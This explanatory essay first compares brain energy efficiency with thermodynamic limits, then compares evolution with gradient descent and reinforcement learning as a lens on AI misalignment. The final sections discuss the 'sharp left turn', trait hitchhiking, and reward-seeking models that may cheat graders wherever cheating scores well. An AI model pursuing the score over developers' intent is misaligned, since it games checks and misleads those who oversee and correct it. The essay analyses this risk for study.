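In late 2021 Yudkowsky estimated that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows, because neurons have to pump thousands of ions through their membranes for every signal. His claim, which the engineer Jacob Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), started a long dispute. Yudkowsky contrasted the brain with ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes the molecule cells use to carry energy. The enzyme may be close to 100 percent efficient, but it is over 1.5 billion years old and all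 metabolism depends on it. He concluded that an AI could in principle be far more efficient than a brain.

### How much energy a computation needs

The physicist Rolf Landauer derived the thermodynamic limit in 1961. To erase a bit is to set it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two possible states become one. The second law of thermodynamics does not let the total number of possible states fall, so the surroundings have to gain what the memory loses, in the form of heat. The minimum is

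E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 0.018 electronvolts (eV), or 3 × 10^(−21) joules.

Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that brains and practical computers need far more than 0.02 eV to hold a bit in place. At that energy, heat disturbs the bit so easily that it is wrong 49 percent of the time. At 0.1 eV the error rate is about 1 percent, and a reliable switch needs about 1 eV.

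Cannell also treats a synapse, the junction between two neurons, as a device that multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection. The number of ions that cross a membrane represents the result. If N ions cross on average, chance shifts the number by about √N, so the synapse can distinguish only about √N levels. An 8-bit number has 256 levels, so representing one would take 256², or about 65,000 ions. He estimates about 100,000 ions, or roughly 6,000 eV per multiplication.

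*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) replies that physics does not require multiplying this way. The minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally is less than 0.32 eV, the energy needed to erase 16 bits.

Cannell assumes that the brain runs on 10 watts and has about 2 × 10^14 synapses, each active about once every two seconds. Dividing the power by the number of events per second gives about 620,000 eV per event. If each event is equivalent to ten multiplications, the upper end of his range, each multiplication uses about 62,000 eV.

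| | Energy per 8-bit multiplication (eV) |
|---|---|
| Minimum according to the reply | 0.32 |
| Cannell's minimum for a synapse | 6,000 |
| Brain | 62,000–620,000 |
| Nvidia B200 chip (2024), at peak speed | 2,800,000 |

The brain therefore uses 10 to 100 times as much energy as Cannell's minimum, or 200,000 to two million times the other minimum. Yudkowsky's figure of half a million lies within the second range, so the two sides disagree mainly about which minimum to use for comparison rather than about how much energy the brain uses.

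### The cost of sending a signal

Cannell puts the brain within about a factor of ten of the limit because he adds roughly 1 watt for sending signals along its wiring. He models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each losing between 0.1 and 1 eV as heat whenever a bit passes. That gives a minimum of roughly 10 to 100 femtojoules (10^(−15) joules) per bit per millimetre, close to what the wires on chips use.

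*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) collects the best arguments from a contest to check Cannell's claims about brain efficiency. Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, considered a metal wire a tenth of a millimetre long whose voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. A signal crosses the wire in about a hundredth of that time, so the voltage is always practically the same along its whole length. No part of the wire copies a bit from another, so Landauer's limit doesn't apply to each nanometre.

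Another entrant calculated the loss in a commercial coaxial cable 100 metres long. Of 1 watt put in at one end, 0.094 watts comes out at the other. The cable can still carry about 160 billion bits per second, so the loss is

0.906 / (160 × 10^9 × 100,000) ≈ 6 × 10^(−17) joules per bit per millimetre

or 0.06 femtojoules, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. The cable is much too thick for a chip, and there are practical reasons why chip wires lose more. But a theoretical minimum cannot have exceptions. The contest's organiser had once given a talk on Cannell's perspective, and the debate left him much more sceptical of it.

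Neither objection shows that the brain could use less energy with the parts it has. A nerve fibre renews its signal along its length by letting ions through its membrane and pumping them back. It may be about as efficient as a fibre of this kind can be, but a designer could use metal instead.

Yudkowsky could not see how a process with so many irreversible steps could come within a factor of a thousand of the limit. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Cannell answers that a synapse doesn't just pass on a bit, but also reads a stored strength, multiplies by it and may then change it. These extra operations help to justify using thousands of electronvolts if ions have to do the work, but not if a digital circuit could do it.

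The remaining dispute is about reversible computing. In principle, a machine can recover most of the energy that holds a bit when it erases the bit. Cannell replies that no ordinary computer does this and that reversible ones may never be practical. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) gives him some support, since Wolpert says that statistical physicists regard logically reversible computing as a non-starter and that the brain's huge energy costs suggest strong selection for efficiency. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes near Landauer's limit. Both could be right, because selection can make a brain very efficient for something built of cells and still leave it far from what physics allows.

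Cannell later agreed that he should refer to limits for "conventional computation". With that qualification his claim is plausible, but it rests on what engineers can currently build and no longer follows from thermodynamics.

### Which forecasts about AI depend on the answer

Cannell cares about the limit because it affects how fast AI could progress. If the brain were a million times less efficient than the practical limit, chips could improve about a millionfold after AI had matched people, perhaps very quickly if AI helped design them. If the brain is already near the limit, chips will have little room left to improve by the time AI matches people, and later progress should be slower.

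By Nvidia's specifications, its A100 chip of 2020 needs about 8 million eV per 8-bit multiplication at peak speed, and the newer B200 needs about a third of that. On Cannell's count, the brain is still 4 to 45 times as efficient, and the real gap is larger because chips also use a lot of energy moving data. Cannell cited an estimate that the chips of 2021 could become only about three times more efficient before miniaturisation ended. The improvement from the A100 to the B200 was already about that large, though part of it came from better circuits for AI rather than smaller transistors.

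The forecast has a bigger problem than the numbers, because AI could surpass even an efficient brain by using more resources. One commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* replied that a superintelligence could make "a brain the size of a factory". Another asked why spending more on materials and energy would not overcome any limit on efficiency. Developers already train AI systems even though brains learn with orders of magnitude less energy, as Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*. Cannell accepts that AI can surpass people but replies that expanding chip production takes time. That is a fair reason to expect slower progress, but it doesn't depend on the brain being efficient.

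Some constraints on the brain don't apply to computers. One of Cannell's reasons why brains are not smaller is that a brain a tenth as wide with the same power would have to shed 100 times as much heat from each square centimetre of its surface, but engineers can cool a chip by pumping cold water past it.

Energy per operation also leaves out how many operations a task needs. Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy compares the brain to the only bridge over a river. Counting the bridge's bricks shows how many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* accordingly expects progress to depend more on finding algorithms as capable as the brain's than on hardware efficiency.

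Low-level efficiency is an even poorer guide to recently evolved abilities. Selection has acted for hundreds of millions of years on how neurons signal, but for only a tiny fraction of that time on language. A rat's brain would probably do about as well as a human one on Cannell's measures, so whatever separates people from rats hardly affects those measures. They could also miss another such improvement that was just as important. Cannell answers that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain plus language, with little new machinery left to refine. But if language made so much difference without making neurons more efficient, that supports his critics.

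None of this refutes Yudkowsky's general claim that designers with other materials, more power and better algorithms could surpass the brain. His figure of half a million is a reasonable estimate of how far the brain is from a physical limit, but it doesn't measure how much better an AI can think or how soon one will.

### Falling short of a criterion and not pursuing it

A product of selection can be less fit than it might have been. It can also fail to pursue fitness, meaning that it does not act in order to leave more offspring. These are separate claims, because something can do well by a criterion without representing it.

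| | Does well by fitness | Does badly by fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues fitness | Someone who wants as many descendants as possible and has them | Someone who wants the same but plans badly |
| Does not pursue fitness | A rod that responds to a single photon | A sinus that drains poorly |

A couple who use contraception also belong in the bottom right-hand cell, but for a different reason from the sinus, which has no aims. The couple can plan, and they use their knowledge of where children come from to have fewer.

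In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky explains how selection could produce such people. Nobody had an explicit concept of genetic fitness before the twentieth century, and an animal cannot aim at something its brain cannot represent. Selection instead produced brains that found things such as sugar and sex rewarding, because these usually led to more offspring. When our ancestors evolved the ability to plan, they used it to get more of the same rewards. Contraception later allowed people to have sex without conceiving.

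Yudkowsky writes that selection's criterion "did not successfully quine". A quine is a program that prints its own code, so he means that the criterion was not copied into the organisms selection produced. He compares this to the backward retina, which a human engineer would also have avoided, and attributes both to selection's inability to redesign a whole system at once.

That may explain why people lack a single goal, but a flawed organ is not evidence that they lack one. People's sinuses would still open near the top even if they wanted nothing except descendants, and fixing the drainage would not stop people from using contraception. The evidence has to come from what people do when something they find rewarding does not help them reproduce.

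Cannell objected in a 2023 essay, *Evolution Solved Alignment*, that humans are a great success by evolutionary standards, because there are now about eight billion of us. But an individual's fitness is relative to others in the same population, so growth in the whole population doesn't measure it. Success also doesn't show what people were aiming at. Eating sugar helped our ancestors multiply, but they ate it because they liked it.

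A stronger objection is that contraception is new. Selection may already favour people who want children for their own sake, and Yudkowsky suggests that a billion more years might produce creatures devoted to reproduction. The example shows what an optimiser's products can do when conditions change suddenly, but not what they would do after much more selection. The sudden change is the relevant case for AI, because developers have to release a system into conditions that differ from its training.

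Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument about AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Someone who knew only that human ancestors needed energy-rich food might have predicted that we would love bear fat with honey and salt. Instead we eat ice cream and sucralose, a sweetener with practically no energy. They argue that an AI trained to be helpful will likewise acquire preferences that happened to go with helpfulness during training, and that nobody can predict what it will want once it has more options.

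One case is enough to refute the claim that a product always pursues its optimiser's criterion. It cannot show how often products fail to do so, or that AI systems will fail, so the argument from evolution to AI depends on how closely AI training resembles evolution.

### Gradient descent compared with selection

Developers train most AI systems by gradient descent. A neural network contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The training program measures the network's error on some examples and works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower it. It then changes every weight at once:

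new weight = old weight − η × slope of the error

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | None | None |
| Step | One mutation, which may have a large effect | A small change to every weight |
| Feedback | Which animals left more offspring | The slope of the error for each weight |
| Parts no longer in use | Mutations gradually break them | They remain unless something shrinks them |

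Gradient descent has no more foresight than selection, because the slope depends only on the present weights. Take the earlier landscape in which ab was a local optimum, and let a and b vary smoothly from 0 to 1:

fitness = 1 − 0.02a − 0.03b + 0.10ab

At a = b = 0, raising either a or b lowers fitness, so a process that follows the slope upwards stays there, just as the population did. But at a = b = 0.5 both slopes are positive, so a and b increase together until they reach AB. Gradient descent can therefore adjust interdependent parts in a single step, which selection can rarely do, but it cannot go through a temporary loss to reach a later gain.

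Gradient descent also gets far more information from each test than evolution does. In a network with a billion weights, a small random change points almost entirely in useless directions. If we try such a change and keep either it or its reverse, whichever helps, the average gain is 0.8/√(10^9), or about one part in 40,000, of the gain from an equally long step along the slope. This difference is large whatever the limit on how many bits evolution can gain per generation.

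Evolution by mutation and gradient descent differ mainly in speed. Stephen Whitelam and colleagues proved in 2021 that if a program makes very small random changes to a neural network and tends to keep those that help, the network on average follows the same path as under gradient descent, with added noise. So evolution's use of mutations is not a good reason to expect it to produce a different kind of product.

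Evolution and the training of neural networks both leave remains of earlier stages. In *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), Naomi Saphra compared researchers who study only the finished network to biologists who explain a trait without considering its evolution. Image-recognition networks, for example, contain units that respond to just one kind of object. Omkar Ranadive and colleagues reported in 2023 that these units appear early in training and that suppressing them then disrupts it, whereas suppressing them later hardly affects accuracy. They described the units in finished networks as vestigial. Assuming that every unit has a present function would repeat the mistake that Gould and Lewontin criticised in biology.

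### Pope's objection

Soares uses "sharp left turn" to mean a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new tasks but its good behaviour does not. He took human evolution as a precedent, because people went from stone tools to space travel with little genetic change. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejects the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023).

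Pope argues that this jump had a cause that AI training lacks. Selection changes genes, which set up a brain's rewards and rough wiring, and the brain then learns for a lifetime. For most of history, nearly everything an animal had learned died with it. Culture let people pass their learning on, so it began to accumulate. AI developers already keep what a network has learned and train it on centuries of human writing, so they have no similar loss to fix. On this view, gradient descent corresponds to a brain's learning during its lifetime, and selection to a developer's search for a better network design.

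He also disputes what modern behaviour shows about training. A person today has a new brain that grew up with ice cream and contraception, not an ancestral brain moved to a city, and it unsurprisingly learned to want different things from one that grew up on the savannah.

Pope is right that culture makes human history a poor precedent for a sudden jump in AI. But he does not show that a jump is impossible, and he names two other ways it might happen: AI systems could speed up AI research, or seek out training data that gives them new abilities. Byrnes replied in 2025 that an AI that keeps learning on its own, as people do, could move far beyond the situations in which its developers taught it to behave well.

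Even if Pope's comparison is right and learning in a brain is the better model for AI training, a learner need not pursue the signal that trained it. People do not simply pursue their brain's reward signals, and many refuse drugs that would strongly stimulate those signals. But parents and teachers do influence what children come to value, which gives some reason to think that developers can influence what an AI comes to value.

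### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) resembles selection most closely. A model attempts tasks, and the training program makes rewarded behaviour more likely. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that some RL methods follow the same equation as simple models of selection. With two possible actions, the probability p of the better one rises at a rate proportional to p(1 − p) times its advantage over the other. Selection likewise changes a variant's share x of the population at a rate of s·x(1 − x), where s is the variant's fitness advantage.

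Researchers can therefore borrow the Price equation, which biologists use to track the average level of a trait, z̄:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[w·Δz]/w̄

Here w is how strongly the process reproduces or reinforces an individual, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term measures how much the trait varies with success. The second covers changes during transmission, such as mutation.

Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers sound confident. The program rewards only correct answers, but confident ones happen to be correct more often, so on average it reinforces them with weight 1.2 and the others with 0.95. The mean weight is 1, the covariance is 0.04, and if nothing else changes, 24 percent of answers will sound confident after one round. Confidence becomes more common because it is correlated with correctness, even though it isn't rewarded itself. Biologists call this hitchhiking when a neutral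 mutation spreads because it lies next to a helpful one.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows the effect in a small artificial system in which every term is known exactly. The reward depended only on an action's quality. A trait that didn't affect the reward still became more common when it was positively correlated with quality, and less common when it was negatively correlated. The equation tracked these changes very well.

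That agreement is weaker evidence of a deep similarity than it seems, because the Price equation is a way of dividing up a change and holds for any process that fits its definitions. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* calls it an accounting correspondence for this reason. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) goes further and proposes one law for learning algorithms and natural selection. But even if they shared an equation, we would still have to measure which traits go together with reward in a particular model.

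*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives an example of an optimiser that lacks foresight. A model played games in which a key usually worked but a hammer was sometimes the better choice. When the model tried both often enough, training closed 74 to 95 percent of the gap between its rewards and the best possible. When it hardly ever tried the hammer, training kept rewarding the key and cut the already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. A rare beneficial mutation can disappear in much the same way, before selection can spread it.

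A model's behaviour at the start of RL matters a great deal. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes rich-get-richer dynamics, in which training amplifies behaviours that are already common. Evolution also depends on its starting point, but developers can choose theirs by changing what a model learns before RL begins.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research take this further in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their method, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so developers can look for the cause of an unwanted trait. They use it to predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn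 a high score and does that.

A simple calculation shows why variety could matter. Suppose training consists of 200 updates, divided equally among k kinds of task. Each update multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by e^0.1. A habit that suits only one kind of task gains twice as much in the exponent, e^0.2, but only from updates on that kind. If reward-seeking starts out a million times less likely than the habit, its odds against the habit at the end are

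10^(−6) × e^(20 − 40/k)

With four kinds of task, the habit is still about 45 times as likely as reward-seeking, but with ten, reward-seeking is about nine times as likely as the habit. *Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern in its own toy model, where reward-seeking dominates if the tasks are varied enough, however unlikely it was at first. Real models may differ, since a habit learned on one task often carries over to others.

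This prediction complicates the lesson Yudkowsky draws from contraception. He argues that people don't pursue fitness partly because ancestral brains could not represent it. A language model has read a great deal about rewards and graders, so it can represent the criterion it is trained on from the start. Varied training might then produce a system that, unlike people, pursues its criterion. That would not make the system safe, because a grader's score is only a stand-in for what the developers want, and a model that pursues the score may cheat wherever cheating scores well.
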